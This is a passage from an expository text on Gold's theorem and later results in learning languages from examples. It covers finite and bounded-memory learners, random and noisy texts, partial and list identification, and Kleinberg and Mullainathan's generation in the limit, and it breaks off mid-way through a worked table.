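The anthropologist Terrence Deacon wrote in 1997 that Gold had proved that a learner could not discover a system as structurally complex as a natural language without explicit error correction. He attributed this to grammatical rules operating in layers hidden beneath the surface of a sentence, which multiplies the rules a learner would have to test. Johnson replies that the problem lies in the relations between languages, not within individual ones. The proof places no restriction on what any one language is like.

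In their 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*, Jeffrey Elman and colleagues suggested that relative clauses have the kind of structure that may make a language unlearnable according to Gold. But only a class of languages, not an individual language, can be unlearnable in Gold's sense. Johnson notes that Elman had found it hard to train a neural network on simplified sentences with relative clauses. Gold's theorem neither predicts nor explains that difficulty, which arose for one kind of learner on one kind of material.

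A class can be learned from positive examples even if it contains infinitely many languages. The philosopher Jesse Prinz described the space of possible grammars as too massive to search without information about which grammars are wrong. Johnson's counterexample is an infinite class in which no two languages share a string, so one example identifies the correct language.

Renaming the strings in a class of languages doesn't change whether the class can be learned, even if the new strings have a more complex structure. If we replace the string of n a's with the n-th sentence on an endless list of English sentences, L₁ contains the first sentence, L₂ the first two, and L∞ all of them. Even if the sentences have relative clauses nested ten deep, a learner for either class could learn the other by translating each example before guessing. Either both classes are learnable or neither is, and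 here neither is, for the same reason as before.

The class of pattern languages is learnable from positive examples, even though it contains languages more complex than any in Gold's chain, which is not learnable. For example, the pattern xx produces every string that consists of some string written twice, such as abbabb, and no context-free grammar can produce exactly that language. Every language in Gold's chain has a regular grammar, which is a much simpler kind.

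A language's complexity can matter indirectly, though it does not itself prevent a learner from identifying the language in the limit. A more powerful kind of grammar usually describes more languages, and the additional ones may create nesting that makes the class unlearnable from positive examples. A complicated language may also be slow to compute with.

### Targets with short descriptions

The same distinction applies to information content, the length in bits of the shortest description of a target. In Gold's model, identifying a target depends on whether the learner's designer can assume some upper limit on its information content, not on how high that limit is.

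Suppose every candidate language has a description of at most n bits in some fixed notation. There is one description of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, for a total of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Each describes at most one language, so the class is finite. If n is 10, for example, the class has at most 2,047 languages.

Gold showed that every finite class is learnable from text. The learner needs only a short table, based on test strings chosen so that, for any two languages in the class, at least one string belongs to one and not the other. A class of N languages needs at most N − 1 test strings. If all the languages start in one group and each new string separates two that are still together, then every string adds at least one group, and there can be at most N groups.

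The learner tracks which test strings have appeared and guesses the language that contains those test strings and no others. If no language matches, it keeps its previous guess. Once every test string in the target has appeared, the learner guesses the target and never changes its guess, because no other test string can appear. For *Equal*, *Both*, *Sorted* and *All*, the test strings can be aab, bb and ba. The learner guesses *Equal* if it has seen none of them, *Both* if it has seen only aab, *Sorted* if it has seen aab and bb, and *All* if it has seen all three.

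Such a learner is always computable, because its table is finite, even if no program can decide which strings belong to the languages. But if the descriptions are arbitrary programs, no general method can find the test strings for the table, since no program can always tell whether two other programs define the same language. The learner may also have to wait a very long time for a test string to appear. Still, the class of all grammars, or all moral codes, that can be described in at most a million bits is learnable in Gold's sense.

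Gold's chain is unlearnable even though each of its members has a short description. Describing Lₙ takes a fixed phrase and the number n, and a million takes only 20 bits to write in binary. L∞ doesn't even need the number. But no limit on description length covers every member of the chain, because n can be arbitrarily large. For any given limit, some learner can identify all the languages within it, but no single learner works for every limit, since it would then identify the whole chain.

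However, a class can be learnable even when its sets need longer and longer descriptions, without limit. Suppose we build a set Rₙ for each n by tossing a coin for every string of n letters over a and b and keeping the strings that come up heads, starting over if none do. There are 2ⁿ such strings, and nearly every set chosen this way cannot be described in much less than 2ⁿ bits. For R₂₀ that is about a million bits, whereas writing the 20 in L₂₀ takes five. But the sets share no strings, so a learner that knows the class can identify the target from one example by counting its letters.

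### A learner that remembers only its last guess

The table learner has to remember which test strings it has seen. Without that memory, a learner can fail even on a class of three languages. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a learner whose next guess depends only on its previous guess and the current example.

Each language contains all multiples of three. The first also contains 1, the second also contains 2, and the third contains both. The learner may guess only these three languages, so its memory is always in one of three states. We can compare its guesses before any example, after 1, after 2, and after 1 followed by 2. If the guess were the same after 1 as after 1 and 2, we could then show the learner all the multiples of three in both cases. It would make the same guesses from then on, although one sequence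 is a text for the first language and the other for the third, so it would fail on at least one of them.

Similar continuations separate every other pair of moments. For instance, showing 2 and then the multiples of three separates the start from the moment after 1, because it gives texts for the second and third languages. The learner therefore needs four different guesses at the four moments, but it has only three.

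The problem disappears if the learner may also guess the set of multiples of three alone. It can start with that set and add 1 or 2 whenever that number appears, so its guess records what it has seen. Lange and colleagues describe a general version for classes of finite thickness in which a program can find all the languages that contain a given string. The learner guesses the set of strings common to all the languages that still fit the examples, and names that set in a way that records which languages they are. At the next example, it recovers the languages from the name and drops those that do not fit.

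Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a learner restricted to guesses from the class can come close to the target. For any finite class of infinite languages, some learner that remembers only its last guess eventually settles on a language that differs from the target in at most finitely many strings. This standard is very easy to meet in their example of three languages. The languages differ only in whether they contain 1 and 2, so even a learner that never changed its first guess would meet it.

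## The assumption that examples may come in any order

Clark and Lappin (2010), in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, stress that Gold's learner has to succeed even on texts that an adversary has arranged to make it fail. The proof of Gold's theorem relies on such texts. Requiring the learner to succeed on only some of the texts for each language could not make its task harder, and might make it possible, depending on which texts remain.

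### Texts that a program can print

One natural restriction, allowing only texts that some computer program could print, does not help a learner that is itself a program. Gold proved Theorem I.8 for these texts, and the earlier example with strings of a's is a simple case, in which the learner names its guesses L₁, L₂ and so on. If the guesses are arbitrary programs, the adversary can't always tell which language a guess describes, but it can defeat the learner by detecting when the learner replaces one program with another.

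When the class consists of L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, together with L∞, the adversary first shows a. It then searches all finite sequences of strings of a's for one that would make the learner change its guess, and shows that sequence. It repeats this with aa, then aaa, and so on. If every search succeeds, the adversary produces a text for L∞ on which the learner never settles. If some search fails, the learner will keep its present guess whatever strings of a's come next. The adversary can then extend the examples so far into a text for some Lₙ or into one for Lₙ₊₁, and the guess is wrong for at least one of the two. In every case, a program can print the text that defeats the learner.

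As Johnson notes, this result holds only if the learner is a program. An ideal learner could have a list of all the programs that print strings forever, and always guess the first one whose output matches the examples so far. It would succeed on every text that a program can print. No program can produce that list, because of the halting problem, but a program can produce the corresponding list for a narrower kind of text.

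### Learning the order of the examples

A text is *primitive recursive* if its n-th string can be computed from n by a program whose loops each have their number of repetitions set before they start. Such a program always finishes. A learner can recognize these programs from their code, so it can list them all as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.

After each example, the learner guesses the first program on the list whose output begins with the examples seen so far, in the same order. Suppose P₄₀ prints the whole text. The learner drops any earlier program once its output differs from the text. If an earlier program's output never differs, it prints the same strings as P₄₀ and so lists the same language. The learner therefore settles on a program that lists the target. Gold allowed guesses in the form of programs that list a language's strings, so the learner has identified the target.

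The same learner works for all recursively enumerable languages, which are the languages that a program can list. Every nonempty language of this kind has a primitive recursive text. The nth example in this text is the latest string that the listing program has printed in its first n steps, so an earlier string repeats when there is nothing new.

For the language L₃, the learner might see the text a, aa, aaa, a, aa, aaa and so on. After three examples it may guess the program that prints n a's at step n, which lists L∞. The fourth example, a, belongs to L∞ but refutes the guess, because that program would have printed aaaa. The learner gets around Gold's theorem because its guess predicts which example comes next, and a positive example can refute that prediction even though it can't rule out a language that is too large.

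Johnson calls the result an anomaly and sees no interesting psychological interpretation of it. The learner succeeds by working out the order of the examples, which would help a child only if adults uttered their sentences in an order fixed by a simple rule. The result also reverses the usual ranking of evidence, in which positive examples are weaker than an informant, which labels every string as in or out of the language. No program can identify all recursively enumerable languages from an informant.

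It also depends on the form of the guesses. If the learner must instead guess a program that decides, for any string, whether it belongs to the language, every superfinite class is again unlearnable, even from primitive recursive texts (Gold's Theorem I.9). In the example with strings of a's, the adversary cycles through the strings of one to n a's while running the learner and the guessed programs a few steps at a time. It shows the string of n + 1 a's only after some guess has rejected that string. A learner that can identify Lₙ must eventually make such a guess, so every string of a's appears, and the learner is wrong about L∞ infinitely often. The text is primitive recursive because the adversary does a limited amount of computing before each example. This method fails if the guessed programs only list strings, because the adversary can't tell whether a program will never list a string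 or just hasn't listed it yet.

### Examples drawn at random

A less artificial restriction is to draw the examples independently at random, with each string of the target having a fixed positive probability. With probability one, every string eventually appears, so the draws form a text. But the texts that an adversary would choose become very unlikely.

Suppose that when the target is L∞, the string of k a's has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so that a comes up half the time, aa a quarter of the time, and so on. A single draw is longer than aaa with probability 1/8. The chance of seeing nothing longer than aaa in 50 draws is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.0013, so a learner that sees this has good reason to doubt that the target is L∞. In an arbitrary text, even 50 million examples with nothing longer than aaa would give the learner no reason to doubt it.

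A learner can turn this into a rule that identifies every language in the chain with probability one. After n draws, it compares the length of the longest string so far with ½ log₂ n. If the string is longer, the learner guesses L∞. Otherwise, it guesses the smallest language that fits.

When the target is L₃, the longest string never exceeds three letters, while ½ log₂ n reaches 3 at the 64th draw. From then on the learner guesses L₃, provided aaa has appeared. For L₁₀, the learner needs about a million draws.

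When the target is L∞, the learner is wrong after n draws only if each draw has at most ½ log₂ n letters. The chance of this is at most e^(−√n), which is below one in 20,000 after 100 draws. The sum of these chances over all n is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the learner is wrong only finitely many times with probability one. Texts on which this learner fails still exist, as Gold's theorem requires, but together they have probability zero.

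### What the learner has to know about the probabilities

The rule works because its designer knew how quickly long strings become rare. Suppose instead that the chance of drawing a string of more than k letters from L∞ is 1/4 for k = 1, 1/16 for k = 2, 1/256 for k = 3 and 1/65,536 for k = 4, with the denominator squared each time. The length of the longest string seen then grows so slowly that it eventually stays below ½ log₂ n, so the learner keeps guessing one finite language after another, although the target is L∞.

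Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, proved an early positive result for context-free grammars that have a probability attached to each rule, so that a grammar determines how often each sentence occurs. The learner gives every grammar a probability in advance, multiplies it by the probability of the examples under that grammar, and guesses the grammar with the highest product. Horning showed that the chance that this learner has found a correct grammar approaches one as examples accumulate. By contrast, Gold's theorem shows that no learner can identify every context-free language from arbitrary texts.

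A grammar that is too large loses because it spreads its probability over sentences that never occur, which leaves less for those that do. In the chain, suppose that the strings of L₃ keep their proportions, so that a, aa and aaa have probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each draw from L₃ is then 8/7 times as probable under L₃ as under L∞, and after 50 draws the factor is nearly 800. Psychologists have used the same effect, which they call the size principle, to explain how people learn moral rules.

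The learner can manage with less knowledge than this. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, require only a procedure that computes a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language, along with a list of programs that decide membership in the candidate languages. Their scheme then learns any such class with probability one. The learner uses the lower bound to judge how long to wait for a string before treating its absence as a sign that it is not in the target.

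Drawing examples at random does not make any unlearnable class learnable if the learner does not know the probabilities. Angluin proved this in 1988, allowing any distribution that gives positive probability to every string in the target language and to no others. If a class is unlearnable from text, every learner fails with probability at least 1/3 on some language in the class under some distribution of this kind. This result left open whether a learner could succeed while switching forever between different correct descriptions of the target. *On the Limits of Language Generation* rules this out by proving that, with probability at least 1/3, the learner names a wrong language infinitely often.

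The idea behind such a result is that the adversary can choose the probabilities instead of the order. Suppose a learner that sees only the string a guesses L₁ by the 1,000th draw. The adversary gives the longer strings a combined probability of one in a million, so the first 1,000 draws are all a with probability 99.9 percent. It assigns nearly all of that millionth to aa, and so little to the strings longer than aa that none is likely to appear before the learner guesses L₂. Continuing in this way yields a single distribution for L∞ on which the learner very probably guesses L₁, then L₂ much later, and so on without end. This construction fails only against learners that cannot reliably learn one of the finite languages from random draws.

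### Whether indirect negative evidence helps

*Indirect negative evidence* is the continued absence of an example that the learner would expect to see if it belonged to the target. Prinz and Cowie argued that children have plenty of it and so don't need correction. In Prinz's version, children predict what they are about to hear, as some neural networks do, and a failed prediction counts against the rule that produced it. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem covers all learners, including those that learn from failed predictions, so this kind of evidence cannot help them learn what the theorem rules out.

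Johnson is right about arbitrary texts. The learner that moved to a smaller language after 1,000 examples without a new string was using indirect negative evidence, and the adversary defeated it by withholding new strings for longer. Prinz and Cowie are right when examples are drawn at random with suitable probabilities, since the rule based on ½ log₂ n identifies the whole chain and its only negative evidence is indirect. If the draws are random but their probabilities could be anything, Angluin's result again supports Johnson.

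Johnson accepts that indirect negative evidence can get a child out of a particular mistake. A child learning English might begin with a grammar that also allows "Kicked Mary the boy", and give it up after never hearing such a sentence. It is easy to design a learner that abandons a guess when the sentences it expects don't appear. Gold's theorem still applies because the same learner must not keep abandoning the larger language when that language is the right one and the missing sentences are merely late.

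The disagreement is therefore about what the learner knows about how often an item would appear if it were in the target. The same knowledge matters in learning rules of conduct. Someone who has never known a neighbor to donate a kidney to a stranger cannot conclude that it is forbidden, because few people would do it even if it were allowed. Never having seen anyone take food from a stranger's plate is better evidence of a rule against it, because people have the opportunity in every restaurant. The theorem does not address whether a normal childhood provides examples with suitable frequencies, which is an empirical question.

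### Random draws and deadlines

No learner can guarantee to identify the language within a fixed number of examples on arbitrary texts, as the case of two languages with a shared string showed. Johnson cites an estimate by the psychologist J. L. Morgan that a child has acquired a language after about 4,280,000 sentences. The first 4,280,000 sentences of a text for English could all be repetitions of one sentence that is also grammatical in another candidate language.

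When examples are drawn at random, a learner that knows enough about the probabilities can identify the language within a fixed number of draws, with a small chance of failure. Suppose again that one language consists of ab and aa, and another of ab and bb. If the second string in each has probability 1/10, the chance that 44 draws are all ab is just under 1 percent. A learner can therefore name the right language by the 44th draw with 99 percent reliability, though never with certainty. If the second string could be arbitrarily rare, no fixed number of draws would guarantee 99 percent reliability, or even 51 percent.

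*On the Limits of Language Generation* proves that the same pattern holds for every class that is learnable from text: some learner's chance of being wrong after n random draws falls almost exponentially with n. But how soon the fall begins depends on the distribution, so the result does not give a single number of draws after which the chance of error is low for every distribution.

### Missing and false examples

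Gold makes the learner's task easier by assuming that texts have no gaps or mistakes, both of which people encounter when they learn from real speech or conduct.

A single false example makes the class of sets that each lack one integer unlearnable. One omission or one false string can make even a class of two languages, such as L₄ and L₅, unlearnable. If a text may leave out one string, a sequence that cycles through a, aa, aaa and aaaa could be a text for either language. If a text may contain one false string, a sequence that also includes aaaaa could be a text for either.

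False strings do less harm when the languages differ in infinitely many strings. The class of *Equal*, *Both*, *Sorted* and *All* remains learnable when a text may contain one false string. The learner guesses the first language on that list that contains all but at most one of the distinct strings seen so far. If the target is *Both*, two strings with unequal numbers of a's and b's must eventually appear, and they rule out *Equal*. A learner that allows k exceptions can handle k false strings. But no learner can succeed on this class if a text may omit infinitely many strings, because the strings of *Equal* alone could then be a text for any of the four languages.

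Deleting a single string from every language in a class can also make a learnable class unlearnable, as *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* notes. For example, adding the string b to L∞, and to no other language in Gold's chain, makes the class learnable. The learner can guess the smallest finite language that fits the examples until b appears, then switch to L∞. Deleting b restores the original chain, which is unlearnable.

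The same paper considers presentations that omit some of the target's strings but still show infinitely many. Exact identification is then seldom possible, so the paper sets a weaker goal. From some point on, the learner's guess must include every string the adversary will ever show and no string outside the target. The guess may be the intersection of several candidate languages.

Some classes that are learnable from complete texts fail even this test. One example is the class of sets that contain every positive integer except one. If the target lacks 1, the adversary can hold back 2 as well and show other numbers until the learner's guess leaves out 2. The guess must eventually do so, since 2 could be the missing number. The adversary then shows 2, which proves that the guess was too small, and repeats the process with the lowest number above 1 that it has not yet shown. Every number except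 1 eventually appears, and the learner's guess is too small infinitely often.

Most of the recent results on imperfect examples concern *generation*, an easier task in which the learner has to produce new correct strings but need not identify the target. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* proves that generation remains possible for every countable class of infinite languages when the adversary shows only an infinite part of the target. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, also allow false strings. They prove that generation is possible for every such class if and only if the fraction of contaminated examples tends to zero, which still allows infinitely many errors.

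Uncountable classes can be much more fragile. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, construct, for every number i, a class for which generation is possible with i omissions or i false strings but not with i + 1. With i = 0, one omission or one false string makes generation impossible. They also describe a class for which generation is possible with any finite number of false strings, but only if the learner knows the maximum in advance. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, study a stricter task, in which the time of the learner's last mistake must not depend on the order of the examples. One false string makes this task impossible for some classes, but if the task is possible for a class with one false string, it is also possible with any larger number fixed in advance.

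Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, return to random draws and drop the assumption that the examples come from one of the candidates. Their learner looks for the candidate most likely to contain the next draw. For any countable class that has such a candidate, a learner can find one with a chance of error that falls almost exponentially with the number of draws. But a guess can be far too large and still qualify, because strings that never occur are, as they put it, "statistically invisible". If the class includes the language of all strings, a learner that always guesses it does as well as any other.

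They therefore also consider a stricter standard, under which no smaller candidate may do as well as the learner's guess. Tell-tale sets matter again under this standard, which a learner can meet if the strings that can be drawn include a tell-tale set for one of the best candidates. They show that without this condition, meeting the standard can be impossible even for a class in which every language has a tell-tale set, since the strings in those sets may never be drawn.

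## The assumption that the learner must settle on exactly the right language

By Gold's standard, a learner succeeds if it offers one guess at a time, eventually describes the target exactly, and never changes its guess after that. *Criteria of Learning*, a textbook chapter on other standards, gives reasons to doubt that real learners meet this one. Physicists kept using Newtonian mechanics to explain things long after they knew it gave wrong predictions about the dispersion of X-rays. Children may never settle on a grammar that matches their parents' exactly, or even on a single grammar.

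Gold's chain of languages, L₁, L₂, L₃, … together with L∞, is a good test of weaker standards. Every superfinite class contains such a chain, so if no learner can meet a standard on the chain, none can meet it on the whole class.

### Switching between correct descriptions

The smallest change is to require only behaviorally correct learning, in which the learner may keep switching between correct descriptions of the target.

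Letting the learner switch between descriptions of the right language does not help with Gold's chain. In the first proof of the theorem, the learner guesses a finite language infinitely often on a text for L∞, and those guesses are wrong however the language is described. A second argument uses a translator that replaces each guess with one standard description of the same language. If the learner's guesses were all correct from some point on, the translated guesses would also all be identical from then on. They would then meet Gold's original standard, which the theorem shows is impossible for this chain.

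This standard does help programs learn certain other classes, because the translator need not be a program. But if every guess must come with a procedure that decides which strings belong to the guessed language, programs can learn exactly the same classes under both standards (Lange, Grieser and Zeugmann, 2005, *Inductive Inference of Approximations for Recursive Concepts*).

This is because a program can now do the translating. After n examples, it goes through a numbered list of all possible guesses and picks the first one that agrees with the learner's current guess on the first n strings over the alphabet. Suppose the learner's guesses have become correct. Each wrong guess listed before the first correct one disagrees with the target about some string, and the program rejects it for good once n is large enough to include that string. The program therefore settles on the first correct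 guess in the list.

### Forgiving some wrong strings

A looser standard lets the final guess include finitely many wrong strings and omit finitely many right ones. Some classes that are unlearnable under the exact standard then become very easy to learn. For example, if the class consists of the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer, a learner can always guess the set of all integers and be wrong about at most one number.

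The same guess works if the class also contains every set that lacks only finitely many integers, but no fixed limit on the number of errors is enough. *Combining Models of Approximation with Partial Learning* (Gao, Stephan and Zilles, 2015) proves this with a locking sequence. Suppose the limit is five errors. If a learner succeeds on the set of all integers, there is a finite sequence of examples, the locking sequence, after which its guesses always lack at most five integers, whatever examples come next. If the target contains every number in that sequence but lacks eleven other integers, each later guess includes at least six numbers that are not in the target.

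Gold's chain remains unlearnable even if the learner is allowed any finite number of errors. Any two finite languages differ in only finitely many strings, so if the target is L₃, a guess of L₅₀₀ is acceptable. The learner only has to work out whether the target is finite or infinite, but it can't do this reliably from positive examples.

1. Suppose the learner succeeds on L∞. Then some finite sequence of strings of a's brings it to a point after which all its guesses are infinite languages, whatever strings of a's follow. Otherwise, as in the proof of Blum and Blum's lemma, an adversary could build a text for L∞ on which infinitely many guesses are finite languages.
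2. Let the longest string in that sequence have 40 a's. A text for L₄₀ can begin with the sequence and then cycle through the strings of L₄₀ forever.
3. The learner keeps guessing infinite languages. Each of them contains infinitely many strings that are not in L₄₀, so the learner fails on L₄₀.

*Two Variations of Inductive Inference of Languages from Positive Data* (Tabe and Zeugmann, 1995) characterizes the classes that programs can learn under this standard. The condition resembles Angluin's, but a language's tell-tale set only has to rule out smaller languages that lack infinitely many of that language's strings. Gold's chain fails even this weaker condition, because every finite language in it lacks infinitely many strings of L∞. The paper also shows that allowing errors makes no further classes learnable from an informant.

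Gao and colleagues prove that no learner can meet even a weaker standard on Gold's chain, one that allows infinitely many errors. The learner must eventually be right about each individual string, and from some point on it must also be right about every string in some infinite set. An adversary first shows a. It then repeats the longest string so far for as long as the learner's guess contains the string with one more a, and shows that longer string when a guess leaves it out. If the adversary gets stuck at aaa, the target is L₃ and the learner is wrong about aaaa forever. If it never gets stuck, the target is L∞, and the learner rejects each new string just before it appears. Every infinite set then contains strings that the learner gets wrong arbitrarily late, so the learner fails the second requirement.

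If the learner only has to be right eventually about each individual string, the task becomes trivial for every language, because the learner can guess exactly the set of strings seen so far. Each string in the target is added to the guess when it first appears and stays there, and a string outside the target is never added. But every guess is finite, so if the target is L∞, every guess lacks infinitely many of its strings.

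### Returning to the right guess forever

Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein proposed a different relaxation in 1986, called *partial identification*. The learner must give one correct description of the target infinitely often and every other description only finitely often. Gao and colleagues report that a single program can partially identify all recursively enumerable languages, which covers every class in Gold's table.

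A simple learner is enough for Gold's chain. It guesses L∞ whenever the latest example is new, and otherwise guesses the smallest language that fits all the examples so far. Given the examples a, a, aa, a, aaa, aaa, it guesses L∞, L₁, L∞, L₂, L∞, L₃.

If the target is L₃, only three examples are new, so the learner guesses L∞ three times and eventually guesses L₃ at every step. If the target is L∞, new strings keep arriving, so the learner keeps guessing L∞. It guesses each finite language only finitely often, because a longer string eventually rules that language out. The learner succeeds in both cases without ever deciding whether the target is finite.

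Gao and colleagues also give a learner for any class whose languages a program can list and test for membership. The learner puts all strings in a fixed order. When a new string x arrives, it searches the part of the list it has reached for a language that contains all the examples so far and no other strings up to x. It guesses the first such language. If the example is not new, or no language qualifies, it guesses the set of strings seen so far. When the target is infinite, x will infinitely often be the earliest string in the target that had not yet appeared. Each time this happens, the examples match the target exactly up to x, and after finitely many mistakes at these moments, the learner guesses the target at every later one.

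The learner's current guess is much less useful in partial identification than under Gold's standard. Under Gold's standard, the guess is always right from some step on, though nothing signals when the learner has reached that step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's phrase for this, "no bell tolls". In partial identification there may be no such step. If a text for L∞ shows each string a million times before moving to the next, the learner above guesses L∞ only once in every million steps, so anyone who acted on its current guess would almost always be acting on a wrong one.

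Choosing the most frequent guess does not solve the problem. If each string is repeated twice as often as the one before, the learner soon has guessed L∞ less often than the finite languages, and L∞ never catches up. No other rule can turn the guesses into a settled answer for every language in the chain, because the learner and the rule together would then identify the chain in the limit, which Gold's theorem rules out.

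Gao and colleagues object that partial identification has no notion of "eventually being correct", and they show how to add a limited one. Their learner uses the examples seen so far to correct each guess on the first m strings, where m is the step at which it first made that guess. The later a wrong guess first appears, the more strings the learner corrects it on, so the learner is eventually right about each individual string. The correct guess keeps the same m, so its corrected version eventually stops changing and still recurs forever. On Gold's chain, no learner can go further and be right about a whole infinite set of strings from some point on.

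### Offering several guesses at once

In *list identification*, the learner makes k guesses at each step, and from some point on the guesses must always include the target language. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Ambuj Tewari prove in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* that this is possible for a countable class of languages exactly when the class can be split into k classes that are each learnable with one guess. It is easy to show that such a split is enough, because the learner can run a separate learner for each part and list all their guesses.

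They also state the condition in terms of tell-tale sets. For two guesses, each language L in the class must have a finite subset T such that every language in the class that contains T and is smaller than L has an ordinary tell-tale set. For three guesses, those smaller languages only have to meet the two-guess condition, and so on.

Two guesses are therefore enough for Gold's chain. The learner can always list L∞ and the smallest language that fits the examples so far. Two guesses are also enough for the class of all finite languages together with any finite number of infinite ones, because the finite languages form one learnable class and the infinite ones form another.

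Other classes need longer lists. Two guesses are enough for the class containing the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one, because the learner can list the full set and the set that lacks only the unseen integer nearest zero. Two are not enough if the class also contains the sets that lack two integers. An adversary can list the integers until the learner's guesses include the full set. It then holds back an integer that has not yet appeared, say 40, until the guesses include the set without 40. Next it also holds back another unseen integer, say 90, until the guesses include the set without 40 and 90. The learner has only one other guess, so it must be omitting either the full set or the set without 40. The adversary goes back to listing the members of whichever set is missing and repeats the process from there. Continuing forever produces a text for a language that the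 learner's guesses omit infinitely often.

Learning the class of sets that lack at most k integers requires k + 1 guesses. If the sets may lack any finite number of integers, no fixed number of guesses is enough. The regular languages include a copy of this class, because removing finitely many strings from the language of all strings of a's leaves a regular language. So two guesses are enough for the smallest superfinite classes, but no fixed number is enough for the regular languages or any of the larger classes in Gold's table.

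Even when a learner's list of guesses includes the right language, more positive examples may never show which guess is right. If the target is L₃, for example, more positive examples never count against L∞, because L∞ contains everything in L₃. Charikar and his co-authors contrast this with ordinary classification, where a list gives no advantage because the learner can test its candidates on more labeled data and keep the best.

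Randomness helps only partly with Gold's chain. A learner could toss a coin once and then either always guess L∞ or always guess the smallest language that fits the examples so far. It would succeed with probability 1/2 on every text. Tabe and Zeugmann cite a theorem by Meyer which implies that no program can do better on this class. They also note that a team of three learners, at least two of which must succeed, can learn only what a single learner can.

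### When no candidate is exactly right

If the examples come from a language outside the class, the agnostic learner of Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju can at best find the candidate that misses the smallest share of the random draws. Suppose the candidates are *Equal*, *Both* and *Sorted*, and the draws are ab 60 percent of the time, bb 30 percent and ba 10 percent. *Equal* and *Both* each miss 40 percent of the draws and *Sorted* misses 10 percent, so *Sorted* is the best guess.

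An obvious method is to keep a list of candidates that grows with the number of draws, and choose the one that has missed the fewest draws so far. The standard analysis of this method guarantees only slow improvement. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju instead choose the last candidate on the list that beats every earlier one by a set margin that shrinks as the list grows. Only finitely many candidates come before the first best one, so the chance of error can fall almost exponentially.

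But there may be no best candidate. If the draws include strings of a's of every length and the candidates are L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on without L∞, each candidate misses some of the draws and a later one always misses fewer. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju construct a class for which this lack of a best candidate makes learning arbitrarily slow. For any learner and any rate of improvement, however slow, some source of draws makes the learner fall behind that rate infinitely often.

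On Gold's chain, a learner can meet this standard by always guessing L∞, because the standard allows guesses that are too large. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju's stricter standard requires the guess to be exactly right whenever the draws cover a language in the class. Under that standard, the chain is again unlearnable if the learner knows nothing about the probabilities.

Whether being "approximately right" is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion depends on which errors are allowed. Allowing finitely many errors doesn't help, because L∞ differs from every finite language on infinitely many strings. A learner can succeed on Gold's chain if it may guess too large a language, keep both a finite and an infinite candidate on its list, or return to the right answer infinitely often without settling on it. But none of these guarantees that the learner will eventually settle on a single guess that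 excludes everything outside the target.

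## Producing correct examples without identifying the language

Every standard so far requires the learner to describe the target, even if the description may be rough or keep changing. In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan dropped that requirement. In *generation in the limit*, the learner outputs one string after each example. It succeeds if, from some step on, every output belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the text. Nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are correct.

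Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable class of infinite languages, some learner generates in the limit from every language in the class, even if an adversary chooses the order of the examples. The result covers the infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages, although no learner can identify either class from positive examples alone.

The languages have to be infinite because a learner would run out of new strings from a finite one. Every superfinite class contains finite languages, so the generation theorem does not cover the classes in Gold's theorem. But leaving out finite languages does not remove the nesting that makes those classes unlearnable. Suppose we add the mark # to the alphabet and replace each string w with the infinitely many strings w, w#, w## and so on. Every nonempty finite language becomes infinite, but the ascending chains remain,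 so no learner can identify the class. A learner can still generate new correct strings after one example. If it has seen ab, it can keep adding marks to ab forever.

### Always right about an unknown target

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version of Gold's proof uses a chain of sets of integers, which shows the same contrast without added marks. Let Lₙ now be the set of integers from −n upward, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let L∞ be the set of all integers. The proof showed that no learner can identify the target.

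Suppose the learner always outputs the smallest positive integer that neither it nor the adversary has used. Every set in the class contains all the positive integers, so every output is correct. The learner doesn't need to determine whether −50 belongs to the target, and it never does.

A learner can output a new string that belongs to every candidate language that fits the examples so far. The target is one of these candidates, so the output must be correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan apply this to the class of infinite arithmetic progressions. If the examples so far are 10 and 16, the target must contain 22, 28, 34 and so on, whatever else it contains.

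Sometimes, however, the fitting candidates have no new string in common. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, each candidate is an increasing arithmetic progression together with any finite set of extra numbers. All the examples so far might be extras. For any number j that has not appeared, one fitting candidate contains just these examples and the integers above j. That candidate excludes j, so no new number is certain to be correct.

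A learner can still succeed on this class if it risks some wrong outputs. It takes the two largest numbers seen so far and adds their difference to the larger one. If the target consists of the positive multiples of 10 plus the extras 3 and 47, the two largest numbers seen will eventually both be multiples of 10. When they are 180 and 200, for example, the learner outputs 220. It may make many mistakes before reaching that point, but only finitely many.

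The learner also can't just go down a list of the candidates and generate from the first one that fits, because of the subset problem. If L∞ comes first on the list and the target is L₃, the learner may output numbers below −3 forever.

### Generating from the last critical candidate

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method also uses a list of the candidates, K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on. After t examples, the learner considers only the first t candidates and discards any that don't contain all the examples. A remaining candidate is *critical* if every remaining candidate earlier on the list contains it. The first remaining candidate is always critical because no other remaining candidate comes before it. The learner then outputs a new string from the last critical candidate.

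Suppose the list begins L∞, L₅, L₂, L₃, L₉, L₀, L₁, L₄, and the target is L₃. A session could go like this.

| Step | Example | Critical candidates, in list order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | L∞ |
| 2 | 1 | L∞, L₅ |
| 3 | 7 | L∞, L₅, L₂ |
| 4 | 6 | L∞, L₅, L₂ |
| 5 | 9 | L∞, L₅, L₂ |
| 6 | 8 | L∞, L₅, L₂, L₀ |
| 7 | −1 | L∞, L₅, L₂, L₁ |
| 8 | −3 | L∞, L₅, L₃ |

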